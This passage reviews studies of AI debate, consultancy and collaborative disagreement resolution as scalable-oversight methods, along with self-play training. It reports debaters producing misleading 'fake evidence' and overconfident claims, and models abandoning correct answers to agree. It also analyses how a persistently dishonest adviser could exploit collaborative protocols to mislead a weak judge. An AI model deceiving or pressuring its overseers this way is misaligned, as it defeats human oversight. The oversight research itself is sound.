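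Participants first picked a general statement. The researchers call those who picked the true one "grounded" and the others "erroneous". Participants then answered a narrower question, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and answered again. Each copy had three turns of at most 100 words and had to argue in line with the general statement that matched its answer. Nobody verified the debaters' claims, and the debaters had no text that was hidden from the participants. In the printed example, the side with the right answer cites Concorde, the British-French supersonic airliner, which some participants may have remembered.

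The study collected 507 human judgments across five conditions. These are the results for single judges, with p-values corrected for the number of tests:

| Condition | Judges | Right before, per cent | Right after, per cent | p |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3 | 48.8 | 1.0 |
| Debate | 92 | 41.3 | 57.6 | .028 |
| Debate, then a different question on the topic | 89 | 50.6 | 58.4 | 1.0 |

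In the debate condition, 19 people moved from the wrong answer to the right one and only 4 moved the other way. The debates evidently contained some useful information. Random switching would also have improved the group's score, because more than half of the group started with the wrong answer, but it would produce 19 or more corrections among 23 switches only about once in 70 tries.

The size of the benefit is less certain. An accuracy of 57.6 per cent among 92 people is not significantly better than guessing (p is about 0.18). It is also not significantly higher than the 48.8 per cent after consultancy when the final scores are compared directly (p is about 0.25). The change within each group is stronger evidence, since consultancy produced 16 corrections and 18 new mistakes. Consultancy also raised average confidence from 57 to 73 out of 100 without improving accuracy.

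Erroneous judges, who started with the false general belief, appeared to benefit most from the debate. Their accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent, though more than half still chose the wrong answer. Grounded judges' accuracy rose from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent. Neither change is statistically significant on its own after correction.

Carro and colleagues' result does not support their claim that the benefit transfers to related questions. Accuracy was 58.4 per cent on the new question and 50.6 per cent on the earlier one (corrected p = 1.0). They point out that final accuracy was almost the same as in the ordinary debate condition, but the confidence interval for that difference runs from −15.0 to +13.3 points, so the data are compatible with both full transfer and no transfer.

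### Model judges and the order of arguments

Carro and colleagues gave the same debates to language models. Without any induced belief, the models' accuracy changed as follows:

| Judge | Before, per cent | After, per cent | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9 | 96.0 | .16 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8 | 91.3 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4o | 86.4 | 84.8 | 1.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3 | 79.0 | .068 |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9 | 90.4 | .044 |
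| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4 | 62.8 | .17 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3 | 47.5 | < .01 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2 | 58.6 | .48 |

Only GPT-5.2 improved significantly. Consultancy was no better for Claude Sonnet 4, whose accuracy fell from 84.4 to 76.6 per cent (p = .041). The five larger models were far more accurate than the people both before and after the debate, although the paper's title contrasts humans who correct themselves with models that don't. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, so the models had little to learn from a debate and could still be misled by it.

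The small models' answers depended mostly on the order of the arguments. Llama was right 83.3 per cent of the time when the argument for the right answer came first, but only 42.4 per cent when the same argument came second. For Gemma, the figures were 67.7 and 27.3 per cent. A judge that depends so much on order can't gain much from better arguments.

The researchers also used the system prompt to give models a true or false general belief. Debate pushed Claude Sonnet 4 further towards whichever belief it had been given. When that belief was false, debate lowered the model's accuracy from 13.1 to 8.1 per cent, whereas consultancy raised it from 11 to 21 per cent. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate raised accuracy from 3.5 to 20.2 per cent. These results may reflect role-play more than belief, because the researchers told the models both to answer from the assigned perspective and to revise it if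 the debate gave them good reasons.

### Several judges

A panel might correct the mistakes of individual judges. Carro and colleagues formed 72 groups of three people who had read the same debate and calculated how each group would have voted. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and in 62.5 per cent afterwards. When they weighted votes by confidence, the figures were 45.8 and 65.3 per cent. Both gains are significant (p = .028), but they do not independently support the main result, because the groups include people from the ordinary debate condition.

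The people in these groups gained 13 points individually, and voting turned this into 19, because a vote exaggerates whichever way the individuals lean.

Discussion did not make the human panels more accurate. In groups that discussed the debate for 3 to 10 minutes, accuracy was 63.0 per cent before and 62.2 per cent after, while average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who deliberated with two language models, accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the increase was not statistically significant.

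Among model judges with induced beliefs, the make-up of the panel mattered more than its size. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach a consensus, their accuracy fell from 49.0 to 44.0 per cent, mainly because panels with a correct majority gave up the right answer or failed to agree. Panels of seven judges drawn at random from five models, with varied personas, improved from 58.3 to 64.3 per cent by discussing the debate. The researchers varied models and personas together, so either could explain the improvement. Increasing the panel from three judges to seven did not significantly change final accuracy.

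Voting also fails if every judge receives the same misleading advice. Combining several verdicts can remove random errors, but it can't supply evidence that a lone adviser has left out. When Khan and colleagues took the majority of three GPT-4-Turbo verdicts on each debate, accuracy rose by 4 points. The same procedure slightly lowered accuracy in consultancy, where the judge hears from only one adviser.

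### Which gaps favour an opponent

An opponent gives the judge a second body of evidence and a reply to the first adviser. For model judges, most of the benefit seems to come from the second body of evidence. Khan and colleagues' model judges were most accurate after one or two rounds, and Kenton and colleagues found no significant difference between one round and three. In Elasky and colleagues' successful pairs, judges gave the same verdict with and without later speeches in 94 to 99 per cent of cases.

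A one-round debate in which both debaters write their speeches simultaneously is nearly the same as double consultancy, the control that Arnesen and colleagues use to isolate the value of rebuttal. Rebuttals may matter more when the debaters are skilled people. In Michael and colleagues' human debates, judges reached a quarter of their mistaken verdicts after only one round, before either debater could answer the other's claims.

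The experiments with human judges by Michael, Khan, Rahman and Carro and their colleagues include neither double consultancy nor a neutral adviser who quotes the best evidence for both answers. They therefore show that hearing both sides is better than hearing one adviser who may be arguing for a falsehood, but they can't show that the two sides have to be rivals. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* does include double consultancy in its comparison of competitive with collaborative debate.

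The case for an opponent is strongest when the judge can't see decisive evidence and the software running the debate can verify what the advisers quote. Both people and capable model judges benefited under those conditions. When the judge can see everything, an opponent helps only if it is better than the judge at spotting errors and the judge is able and willing to check its objections. People with mistaken beliefs may benefit even without verified evidence, but this finding rests on small samples.

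One-sided advice can still make the judge more accurate overall than debate if the adviser is usually right and free to choose its answer. But an opponent may be worth having when accepting a wrong answer does much more harm than rejecting a right one. For example, a hospital may be unable to undo the harm from accepting a wrong diagnosis, whereas a café owner loses little by querying a correct invoice.

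## Competitive and collaborative debate compared directly

Two studies keep the models fixed and vary the agents' goals. Chen, Niu and colleagues, whose theory ranks collaboration first and competition last, tested all three kinds of debate on finding mistakes in a model's answers. Jiang and colleagues compared fixed-position debate with a procedure in which two advisers look for the source of their disagreement and may change their minds. Collaboration beat competition in both studies but did not clearly beat simpler arrangements, such as two advisers who never talk to each other.

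### Looking for mistakes

Chen and colleagues mainly used ReaLMistake, a collection of model responses in which people have marked the errors. GPT-4 wrote 420 of them, 140 for each of three tasks: writing a maths problem that meets a list of requirements, checking claims against evidence, and deciding whether a question has an answer. About 62 per cent of the responses contain an error. The agents and the judge read the whole task and response, so the agents can't quote from a document that the judge hasn't seen.

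In both competitive and collaborative debate, one agent argues that the response contains an error and the other argues that it doesn't. In collaborative debate, each agent is also told to add what the other missed and accept what the other gets right. The judge, usually the same model as the first debater, is told to choose the correct answer from the evidence and to distrust any quotation that the software could not match to the original text.

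The researchers score each method with F2, which combines precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged responses that contain an error, and recall is the share of flawed responses that the method flags.

F2 = 5 × precision × recall / (4 × precision + recall)

The formula gives recall more weight because a missed error is usually worse than a false alarm. A detector with 60 per cent precision and 90 per cent recall scores 82, while one with 90 per cent precision and 60 per cent recall scores 64.

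### A large gap and a small one

With GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B as the debaters, collaborative debate had an average F2 of 83.5 over ten runs, consensus-seeking discussion 82.1 and competitive debate 62.1. The better of the two models scored 81.0 alone, about 19 points more than competitive debate. Collaborative debate beat consensus-seeking discussion by only 1.4 points, though Chen and colleagues report that this difference is statistically significant. But all ten runs used the same 420 responses, so they show that the result is repeatable on those responses, but not whether it would hold for others.

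F2 also gives a high score to any method that flags nearly everything. A detector that called every response wrong without reading it would have 100 per cent recall and 62 per cent precision, for an F2 of about 89. The best average for a model or a debate in the main results table of an earlier version of the paper is 86.3, while people scored 92. The same is true of a second set of responses by the weaker model Llama 2, about 81 per cent of which contain errors. Calling all of them wrong would score about 95, and the best debate scored 94.3.

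The gap between competition and collaboration may partly reflect how many responses each method flags. The earlier version reports F1, which weights precision and recall equally, as well as F2. From these two scores and the number of flawed responses, we can calculate how many responses each method flagged and how many of those flags were right. The table gives these counts for single runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Each task has 140 responses, 87 of them flawed.

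| Method | Maths: flagged | Maths: errors caught | Maths: verdicts right, per cent | Answerability: flagged | Answerability: errors caught | Answerability: verdicts right, per cent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competitive debate | 84 | 57 | 59.3 | 48 | 34 | 52.1 |
| Collaborative debate | 135 | 87 | 65.7 | 120 | 78 | 63.6 |
| GPT-4o-mini alone | 129 | 85 | 67.1 | 107 | 68 | 58.6 |
| Flagging everything | 140 | 87 | 62.1 | 140 | 87 | 62.1 |

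Collaborative debate beats competitive debate by 24 points of F2 on the maths task and 40 on answerability, but by only 6 and 11 points in the share of right verdicts. Most of the difference in F2 arises because the judge was less likely to flag anything after a competitive debate. The judge was also less accurate after competitive debate, and did worse than flagging everything would have, so collaborative debate still comes out ahead. But it barely improves on GPT-4o-mini alone in the number of right verdicts, with 181 against 176 over the two tasks together.

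In the earlier version, collaborative debate scored 86.3, while GPT-4o-mini scored 82.0 with 14 samples and about the same number of tokens. Some of that 4.3-point difference may arise because collaborative debate flags more readily. An ordinary measure of accuracy would show how much.

Results from other pairs of models are more favourable to collaboration. Across six pairings, collaborative debate was the only form whose average F2 exceeded that of the stronger debater alone. Consensus-seeking discussion helped when the two agents were about equally good, but when one was stronger, the result tended towards the average of the two because the stronger agent gave up correct verdicts. Competitive debate lost 14 to 45 points in four of the six pairings.

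Because different models make different mistakes, a judge who always sided with whichever agent was right would make 18 to 77 per cent fewer errors than the better agent, depending on the pair and the task. No form of debate reduced errors by nearly that much.

### Which part of the protocol helps

Collaborative debate differs from competitive debate in more than its goal. In the collaborative version, software checks quotations, the agents state how confident they are, and each agent audits its own argument for possible mistakes. The protocol also skips the debate when both agents start with the same verdict. Any of these differences could raise the score even if the goal stayed the same.

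The first three turn out to matter little. Chen and colleagues removed them one after another, with Llama-3.1-70B as the judge, and measured F2:

| Version of collaborative debate | Maths | Fact-checking | Answerability | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 90.06 | 88.98 | 79.74 | 86.26 |
| Without quotation checks | 89.69 | 88.30 | 80.47 | 86.15 |
| Also without stated confidence | 89.21 | 86.72 | 82.09 | 86.01 |
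| Also without self-audits | 89.88 | 84.05 | 82.80 | 85.58 |

The average combines two opposite effects. Without the extra instructions, the score fell by five points on fact-checking, where the agents have long passages of evidence to quote from, and rose by three points on answerability, where they mostly rely on what they know. This fits the theory that checking helps when the agents have evidence to check.

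With Llama as the judge, as in the table, competitive debate scored 80.22 and consensus-seeking discussion 85.50. The stripped version beats competitive debate by about five points and consensus-seeking discussion by less than a tenth of a point. The rest of the full version's lead over consensus seems to come from the extra instructions, which agents in a consensus-seeking discussion could also follow. Chen and colleagues note that even the stripped version far outperforms both, but they compare it with scores of 57.34 for competition and 75.40 for consensus, which come from earlier runs with GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

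Changing the judge moved competitive debate's scores by almost 23 points and collaborative debate's by 0.03. According to Chen and colleagues, this is because collaboration produces balanced transcripts that any competent judge can evaluate. The skipping rule is another reason, since the judge doesn't evaluate cases on which the agents agree and so can't get them wrong.

Debating only the cases on which the agents disagree could also account for much of the headline gap. Without that rule, competitive debate reopens settled cases and makes one agent argue against a verdict that both had reached. Simple voting keeps any verdict the two models share and otherwise picks one of their verdicts at random. In an earlier ten-run test, it had an average F2 of 79.4, against 62.3 for competitive debate and 83.4 for collaborative debate. If competitive debaters also skipped the cases they agreed on,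 they would match voting even if the judge picked verdicts at random in the rest, which would close 17 of the 21 points between competitive and collaborative debate.

But the skipping rule can't be the whole explanation, because collaboration also did much better in a test where the rule seems not to have applied. Chen and colleagues had two copies of GPT-4o-mini debate each other with the model's randomness turned off. The copies should nearly always have started with the same verdict, so the skipping rule would have left the judge almost nothing to decide. Yet replacing the judge with the weaker Mistral-7B lowered the collaborative score from 80.9 to 74.4, so the judge must have been deciding many cases. Competitive debate scored 61.2 with the first judge and 53.2 with the second. Whether the prompt tells agents to compete or collaborate therefore matters even when they have to discuss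 a verdict they already share. Neither form of debate did better than GPT-4o-mini alone, though, which scored 82.2.

### What competitive debaters do to the evidence

Chen and colleagues read the transcripts for an explanation and found that competitive debaters often produced what they call fake evidence. This mostly means misreading the task rather than inventing documents. A debater claims that the instructions require something they don't, then faults the response for lacking it. In the café dispute, agent B would be doing this if it insisted that the contract requires the owner's signature when the clause requires only written approval.

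The other common fault is overconfidence, as when one debater calls a response "fundamentally flawed" to sway the judge. Consensus-seeking agents instead repeated each other almost word for word without checking anything. When the researchers scored transcripts for all three behaviours, collaborative debate had less of each, though some overconfident claims remained.

An agent with an assigned side sometimes has no honest case to make. If a response is flawless, the agent arguing that it contains an error can only concede, quibble or make something up, and the competitive prompt rules out conceding. Fabrication therefore results at least partly from assigning sides without regard to what the agents believe. A human barrister can decline to make a hopeless argument and still represent the client. The collaborative prompt similarly lets the agent state its best point, admit that the point is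 weak and leave the decision to the judge.

Matching quotations catches little of this because the software can confirm that a sentence appears in the instructions, but not that the debater has understood it correctly. This may be why removing the check did so little harm.

When Llama-3.1-70B and DeepSeek-R1 debated the maths problems, the researchers counted how many of the human-marked errors each method found. Collaborative debate found 44.1 per cent of the mistakes in number format, while competitive debate and DeepSeek-R1 alone each found 38.2 per cent. Competitive debate missed every calculation error and every case of missing content. DeepSeek-R1 had found some of these by itself, including a calculation error, so the competitive format pooled knowledge poorly here by leading the judge to overlook errors that one debater could already identify. However, the categories are small. The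 percentages for missing content fit a group of seven errors, so a single error can move a figure by 14 points.

### Competition mathematics

Chen and colleagues also tried the three forms of debate with two small models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, on AIME 2024, a set of 30 difficult problems from an American mathematics competition. The table shows how many problems each method solved with a given number of model calls.

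| Method | 4 calls | 8 calls | 16 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B alone | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Llama-3.1-8B alone | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Competitive debate | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Consensus-seeking discussion | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Collaborative debate | 3 | 3 | 6 |

The paper reports a gain of about seven percentage points, or two problems out of thirty, over the best single model at 16 calls. With fewer calls, collaborative debate solved one problem fewer than Qwen alone, and with four calls competitive debate did best. These numbers are too small to rank the methods.

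The result is clearer on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Accuracy under competitive debate fell from 88.4 per cent with 4 calls to 47.4 per cent with 8, while under collaborative debate it stayed at about 90 per cent. The single models also scored about 90 per cent, so collaboration avoided the drop but showed no clear gain over using one model.

### Finding the crux

The debaters in that study keep their sides until the judge decides, whereas Jiang and colleagues let debaters switch sides. Their procedure, disagreement resolution, is based partly on human mediation and on double crux, a technique in which two people look for the point that would change their minds if they turned out to be wrong about it.

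1. Two advisers answer a multiple-choice question separately and give their reasons.
2. Each reads the other's answer and lists every concrete conflict between them, such as a different number, a different concept or an unstated assumption.
3. For each conflict, the adviser names the side with the stronger argument: itself, the other or neither.
4. The adviser keeps its answer or adopts the other's, rewrites its reasoning and rates its confidence as low, medium or high.
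5. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the advisers agree or have had five turns. A weaker model then judges the result and may reject even an answer on which both advisers agree.

In one of the printed examples, the advisers have to make 24 from the numbers 3, 3, 7 and 7, using each exactly once, and say which intermediate result they need. The solution is (3 + 3/7) × 7, so the right choice is 3/7. Claude Sonnet 4 found it, but GPT-4o chose 6, citing 3 × 7 + 3 = 24, which leaves out one of the sevens and does not produce 6 as an intermediate result.

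On the first turn, each adviser convinced the other, so GPT-4o switched from 6 to 3/7 and Claude switched from 3/7 to 6. On the second turn, both switched back. On the third, GPT-4o switched to 3/7 again, but Claude noticed the unused seven and kept its answer of 3/7, so they agreed on the right answer. If Claude had switched and GPT-4o had not, they would have agreed on 6, which is wrong.

The fixed-position debate about the same puzzle was much more orderly. In the second round, Claude pointed out that GPT-4o had no complete solution. It kept asking for one and later identified the unused seven. The judge chose 3/7. Because positions were fixed, an adviser could not abandon a correct answer during the debate.

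### Better than debate, close to independent advice

The puzzle is an exception, since disagreement resolution beat debate in 10 of the 12 combinations of advisers, judge and test. Jiang and colleagues tested two pairs of advisers and two weak judges, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B, on expert-level questions from GPQA, SuperGPQA and Humanity's Last Exam. The judges saw the same material as the advisers, so their only disadvantage was weaker ability. For comparison, the researchers also ran double consultancy, in which each adviser argued for five turns without replying to the other.

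| Average accuracy, per cent | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Both pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 19.2 | 19.9 | 19.6 |
| Debate | 52.2 | 46.3 | 49.2 |
| Double consultancy | 59.3 | 54.6 | 57.0 |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5 | 67.6 | 62.1 |
| Better adviser, without a judge | 64.4 | 64.9 | 64.6 |

These figures cover only questions on which the advisers disagreed and one of them was right, so someone picking between the two answers at random would be right half the time. Judges who had read five rounds of debate were right 49.2 per cent of the time. They did much better than they could alone, but only because the debate had reduced the options to two.

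Double consultancy scored eight points higher than debate. The judges read both sides in both, so the obvious difference is that the debaters answered each other. Rebuttal seems to have made the truth harder for such weak judges to find.

Disagreement resolution beat double consultancy by five points on average, but the lead came entirely from GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2. With GPT-4o and Claude, the judges did better under double consultancy, where the advisers never spoke to each other. Always taking the stronger adviser's answer would have worked even better, but a user would need to know which adviser was stronger.

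The filter reasonably excludes questions on which the two advisers agree from the start, since they have nothing to resolve and assigning one of them a false answer would create an artificial dispute. But the 13-point lead over debate therefore applies to only a fraction of all questions. If the advisers disagree, with one of them right, on a quarter of the questions, the lead comes to about three points overall. The filter also excludes questions that both advisers get wrong, where neither procedure has a correct answer to start from.

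A procedure could also score well just by leading the weaker adviser to defer, because the stronger adviser in each pair was right on about 65 per cent of the remaining questions. Jiang and colleagues therefore removed questions at random until each adviser was right about half the time. Across the 12 combinations, disagreement resolution then averaged 58.8 per cent and debate 42.4. Deferring to either adviser would give about 50 per cent, so the extra nine points for disagreement resolution suggest that the better argument won more often than the worse one. This is the best evidence in either study that cooperating agents can find something out by talking.

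The comparison still doesn't isolate the effect of the agents' goal. Besides aiming for the truth, the advisers in disagreement resolution may change their answers, must list their conflicts and can stop early. Their judge reads their latest positions in a few numbered steps, whereas a debate judge reads five rounds of speeches. A very small model such as Gemma-3-4B may judge better just because the text is shorter. A debate in which agents try to win but may concede would separate some of these effects.

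### Agreement on the wrong answer

The judge in disagreement resolution can overrule the advisers but almost never does. GPT-4o-mini accepted 363 of the 365 answers on which GPT-4o and Claude agreed, and all 242 on which GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 agreed. The two pairs left only 12 disputes unresolved. Final accuracy therefore depends almost entirely on which adviser concedes.

The model with the right answer often gave in to the one with the wrong answer. Judging by the accuracy figures and the number of agreements, about 40 per cent of the answers that GPT-4o and Claude agreed on were wrong, compared with about 30 per cent for the other pair. On Humanity's Last Exam, GPT-4o and Claude fell into an agreement trap on roughly six questions in ten, settling on a wrong answer although one of them had started with the right one. In double consultancy, where the models had no chance to agree, the judges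 answered 57 to 58 per cent of questions correctly.

Jiang and colleagues counted how often each adviser kept or changed a right or a wrong answer. From these shares one can calculate how readily each of them gave up an answer, depending on whether it was right:

| Adviser | Gave up a right answer, per cent | Gave up a wrong answer, per cent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86 | 87 |
| GLM-4.6 | 59 | 69 |
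| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44 | 49 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 27 | 48 |

An ideal adviser would have a low number in the first column and a high one in the second. GPT-4o changed its answer nearly every time, whether it was right or wrong. Its concessions therefore don't indicate which answer was right, even though each came with a list of conflicts and a verdict on who had the stronger argument. Kimi K2 was the only one of the four to hold on to right answers much more firmly than wrong ones, which probably explains why its pair gained so much more from talking.

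The advisers' reported confidence also gave little warning of their mistakes. It matched the outcome fairly well when they ended a turn with the right answer and badly when they ended it with the wrong one, as would happen if an adviser were confident in both cases.

Telling advisers to stand firm doesn't seem to help. On GPQA with GPT-4o, the judge was right on 84 of 126 questions when one adviser was told to resist agreement, 86 when it was told to seek agreement, and 85 with the ordinary prompt. The results for Claude varied just as little. Selecting the most persuasive of several arguments also made little difference. Wynn and colleagues found similar conformity in group discussions, where accuracy fell even when the stronger models outnumbered the weaker ones.

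### Stronger judges

Jiang and colleagues added GPT-4 as a third judge for the GPT-4o and Claude pair and ranked the three judges on each test by how well they did alone. Disagreement resolution beat debate by 6.3 points with the weakest judge but trailed it by 3.7 and 2.8 points with the two stronger ones. The researchers suggest that a capable judge can use the conflict in a debate, whereas a weak one does better approving a shared conclusion.

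Their theorem about judges also gives reason to expect a reversal. The judge's ability matters little when the advisers nearly always agree, and this pair was still split on only 2 of 367 questions.

The differences are small and come from one pair of advisers and a handful of judges, so the point at which debate becomes preferable is unknown. The judge's ability may not be the only thing that matters. In the error-detection study, GPT-4o-mini and Llama-3.1-70B were about equally good at the task alone, yet competitive debate scored 57 with one as the judge and 80 with the other. A developer choosing a protocol would have to test the particular judge on debates, because its score on the task doesn't predict how it responds to a confident advocate. All the judges in both studies were models, and Carro and colleagues' experiment suggests that people may respond differently.

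### Advisers who don't want the truth

Jiang and colleagues assume that advisers generally follow their instructions and reason reliably. They write that debate and disagreement resolution are "similarly vulnerable" if a model is fundamentally dishonest. The assumption is reasonable for comparing today's models on exam questions, but much less convincing as a defence of replacing debate, because Irving and colleagues proposed debate precisely for the case in which an adviser might lie and the judge couldn't tell.

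The two procedures don't look equally vulnerable. Suppose one adviser is dishonest and never gives up its false answer, while the other is honest and open to persuasion. In a debate, the honest adviser has to go on opposing the falsehood to the end, and even a judge who guesses will side with it half the time. In disagreement resolution, the honest adviser is free to concede. Kimi K2 gave up a right answer in about 27 per cent of its turns. If that rate stayed the same over five turns, the chance that it would give in at some point is

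1 − 0.73⁵ ≈ 0.79

For Claude, with a rate of 44 per cent, the figure is about 95 per cent. Both figures are probably too high, since an adviser that has held out for three turns is likely to hold out for a fourth. But the advisers in the experiment faced partners who sincerely believed their answers and sometimes conceded, and a determined liar would do neither. Once the honest adviser concedes, the judge sees two experts agreeing and almost certainly accepts their answer.

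The collaborative debate of Chen and colleagues is safer in this respect. Its agents may admit that a point is correct, but they keep their sides, and the judge reads the remaining disagreement. But it skips cases on which both agents agree, so two agents with the same false belief, or the same reason to deceive, would never be challenged. Competitive debate does challenge shared verdicts, though on ReaLMistake this mostly misled the judge.

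That disadvantage may be acceptable if deception is a real possibility. These two studies don't show how much competitive debate would help in that case, because neither included an adviser that was trying to deceive. Testing this would be inexpensive. One adviser would be told to defend a wrong answer no matter what, while the other would get the ordinary prompt for each procedure and would not know about its partner's instructions. The judge would decide as before. If collaboration still did better, the main argument for assigning an opponent would be much weaker.

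## Training by competition and training by cooperation

AgentCourt's lawyers learn by adding to their notes, while the model behind them stays the same. Developers can also change the model itself through self-play, in which it plays a game or debates against a copy of itself. A scoring rule determines each side's reward, and training adjusts the weights to make the better-rewarded moves more likely. Because a reward shapes the model's behaviour over thousands of attempts, while a prompt only describes a goal, training should be a good place to see whether conflict teaches more than cooperation.

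### One negotiation, three rewards

*Efficacy of Language Model Self-Play in Non-Zero-Sum Games* (Liao, Tomlin and Klein, 2024) is an early direct comparison that trained one model on one game with three different rewards. In the game, two players divide a set of five to seven books, hats and balls. Each player knows what the items are worth to itself but not to the other. They exchange messages, and then each privately submits the share it wants. If the two shares don't add up to exactly the original set, both players get nothing.

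Let X be the points a player's own items are worth to it, and Y the points the other player gets. The player's reward is

R = X + λY

With λ = 1, both players receive their combined points, so the game is fully cooperative. With λ = 0, each receives only its own points. This game is semi-competitive because the players have different goals but both lose if they fail to agree. With λ = −1, one player's gain is the other's loss.

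Suppose there are two books, one hat and three balls. A book is worth 1 point to player A and 3 to player B, the hat is worth 5 to A and 1 to B, and a ball is worth 1 to either. These are the rewards for A and B:

| Outcome | λ = 1 | λ = 0 | λ = −1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A takes the hat and three balls, B the books | 14 and 14 | 8 and 6 | 2 and −2 |
| A takes the hat and two balls, B the books and one ball | 14 and 14 | 7 and 7 | 0 and 0 |
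| No agreement | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 |

Cooperating players don't care who gets the third ball, but they need to find out that B values the books more, so both gain from being open about their values. Semi-competitive players will haggle over the ball but still prefer either deal to none. In the strictly competitive game, B does better by rejecting the first deal. B has no reason to reveal what the books are worth to it, and A has no reason to believe what B says. Game theorists call such messages cheap talk, and Liao and colleagues note that communication is useless between fully rational players in this kind of game.

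In each round of training, GPT-3.5 played 500 games against itself. The researchers kept the dialogues of players who scored above average, trained the model on them, and repeated this up to ten times. They also recruited people online to play against the models and paid them according to their points. The table shows the average scores, and the "after" columns give those from the best round of training.

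| Reward | Self-play, before | Self-play, after | With people, before | With people, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperative | 0.7 | 12.1 | 4.6 | 11.6 |
| Semi-competitive | 0.4 | 5.8 | 0.8 | 4.9 |

The two rows use different scales because the cooperative reward counts both players' points. Two semi-competitive players who average 5.8 points each have 11.6 between them, compared with 12.1 for the cooperative pair. By this measure, players rewarded only for their own points learned to create nearly as much value as the cooperative players.

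The models mostly learned to reach a valid agreement. Before training, GPT-3.5 did so with itself in only 6.8 per cent of games, often because it invented items or submitted impossible proposals. Afterwards it agreed in 91.0 per cent of cooperative and 96.4 per cent of semi-competitive games. In semi-competitive games with people, scores rose with training overall but not among the games that ended in agreement, so the model hadn't learned to negotiate better terms. Even after training, only 38 per cent of its cooperative games with people and 49 per cent of its semi-competitive ones ended in a division that nobody could improve for one player without hurting the other.

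Semi-competitive training didn't make the model more deceptive either. GPT-4 checked the dialogues for messages that misstated a player's values, proposed something impossible or contradicted the agreement. By its count, the share of such messages fell from 27 to 6 per cent in semi-competitive games and from 24 to 4 per cent in cooperative ones. Cooperative conversations grew longer, and the players often listed their exact values, while semi-competitive conversations became shorter and used fewer different words.

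Much of this improvement didn't require self-play. GPT-3.5 scored 11.0 in cooperative games with people after Liao and colleagues trained it on successful games played by GPT-4. Self-play then raised its score only to 11.7. In the semi-competitive game, self-play raised the score more, from 4.2 to 5.8.

Strictly competitive training did not improve the model's play against GPT-4, which the researchers used as a test because the average score in zero-sum self-play is always zero. About 95 per cent of preliminary games with people ended without agreement. The model had learned to write down the other player's share instead of its own. When two copies both make this mistake, their shares still add up, so the game records an agreement. But if the model writes "two books" because player B should get them, and a human B also writes "two books", both claim the same books and the deal fails.

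Liao and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of useful examples. So few strictly competitive games ended with a positive score that they also had to train on scoreless games that reached an agreement, and this training spread the inverted proposals. The failure is weak evidence about competition in general, because other zero-sum games are better suited to training. In this one, a player who expects to lose from a deal should refuse it, so strict competitors have few reasons to agree and little to learn from talking.

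### Contests that improve reasoning elsewhere

Adversarial Taboo is a game played entirely through conversation. An attacker knows a secret word and tries to get the defender to say it unknowingly. The attacker can't say it first. The defender tries to work out the word and announce it, but loses if the guess is wrong. The game is a draw if nobody has won after a fixed number of turns. If the word is "conversation", the attacker might ask what two friends do over coffee, and a careless defender would use the word in the answer.

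In *Self-playing Adversarial Language Game Enhances LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Hu and colleagues (2024) first trained small models to imitate GPT-4's games so that the models would follow the rules. The models then played against themselves for three rounds, and training reinforced the winners' moves. The researchers also trained models on two games without an adversary, 20 Questions and Guess My City, in which one player asks questions to identify what the other has in mind. The table gives LLaMA-2-7B's average score on eight tests of reasoning and knowledge, which was 49.17 before any of this training.

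| Game | After imitation | After self-play |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarial Taboo, one round | 50.22 | 51.69 |
| Adversarial Taboo, three rounds | 50.22 | 52.58 |
| 20 Questions | 46.43 | 47.79 |
| Guess My City | 49.46 | 48.78 |

Cheng and colleagues credit the adversarial set-up for Taboo's lead. But the 20 Questions model was almost four points behind before self-play began. Self-play then improved it by 1.36 points, close to the 1.47 points from one round of Taboo. Taboo also drew its secret words from a list of the 50,000 most frequent English words, while the usual list for 20 Questions has 168 everyday objects. Cheng and colleagues suggest that Guess My City did badly because its topics are too narrow. A cooperative guessing game with 50,000 words would be a much better control.

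Ordinary training also accounts for part of the gain. After imitating GPT-4's Taboo games, LLaMA-2-7B scored 51.20 with further training on general instructions but no self-play. It scored half a point higher with one round of self-play and 1.4 points higher with three. For the larger Baichuan-2-13B, the differences were 0.3 and 0.95 points. The benefits are real but small. Cheng and colleagues didn't investigate whether the models had also learned to bluff or cheat.

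Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, report much larger gains from three simple contests: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, a tiny form of poker in which each player holds one card. A poker player who faces a bet while holding the lowest card, which cannot win, loses one chip by folding and two by calling. The model learned to go through such cases one by one and compare their expected values, and Liu and colleagues found that it did the same when solving mathematics problems.

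They compared self-play with ordinary fine-tuning on 25,000 games played by a stronger model. The table gives average scores on eight tests, most of them in mathematics.

| Model | Before | Copying expert games | Self-play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
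| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

Self-play beat copying for every model, so the models learned something from playing that they did not learn from imitation. However, the three models that gained 8 to 10.5 points are base models, which have not yet been trained to follow instructions. The last two, which already had further training, gained only 2.0 and 1.4 points. Some of the large gains may therefore come from skills that ordinary training would also have taught, such as reasoning in steps and finishing with a clear answer.

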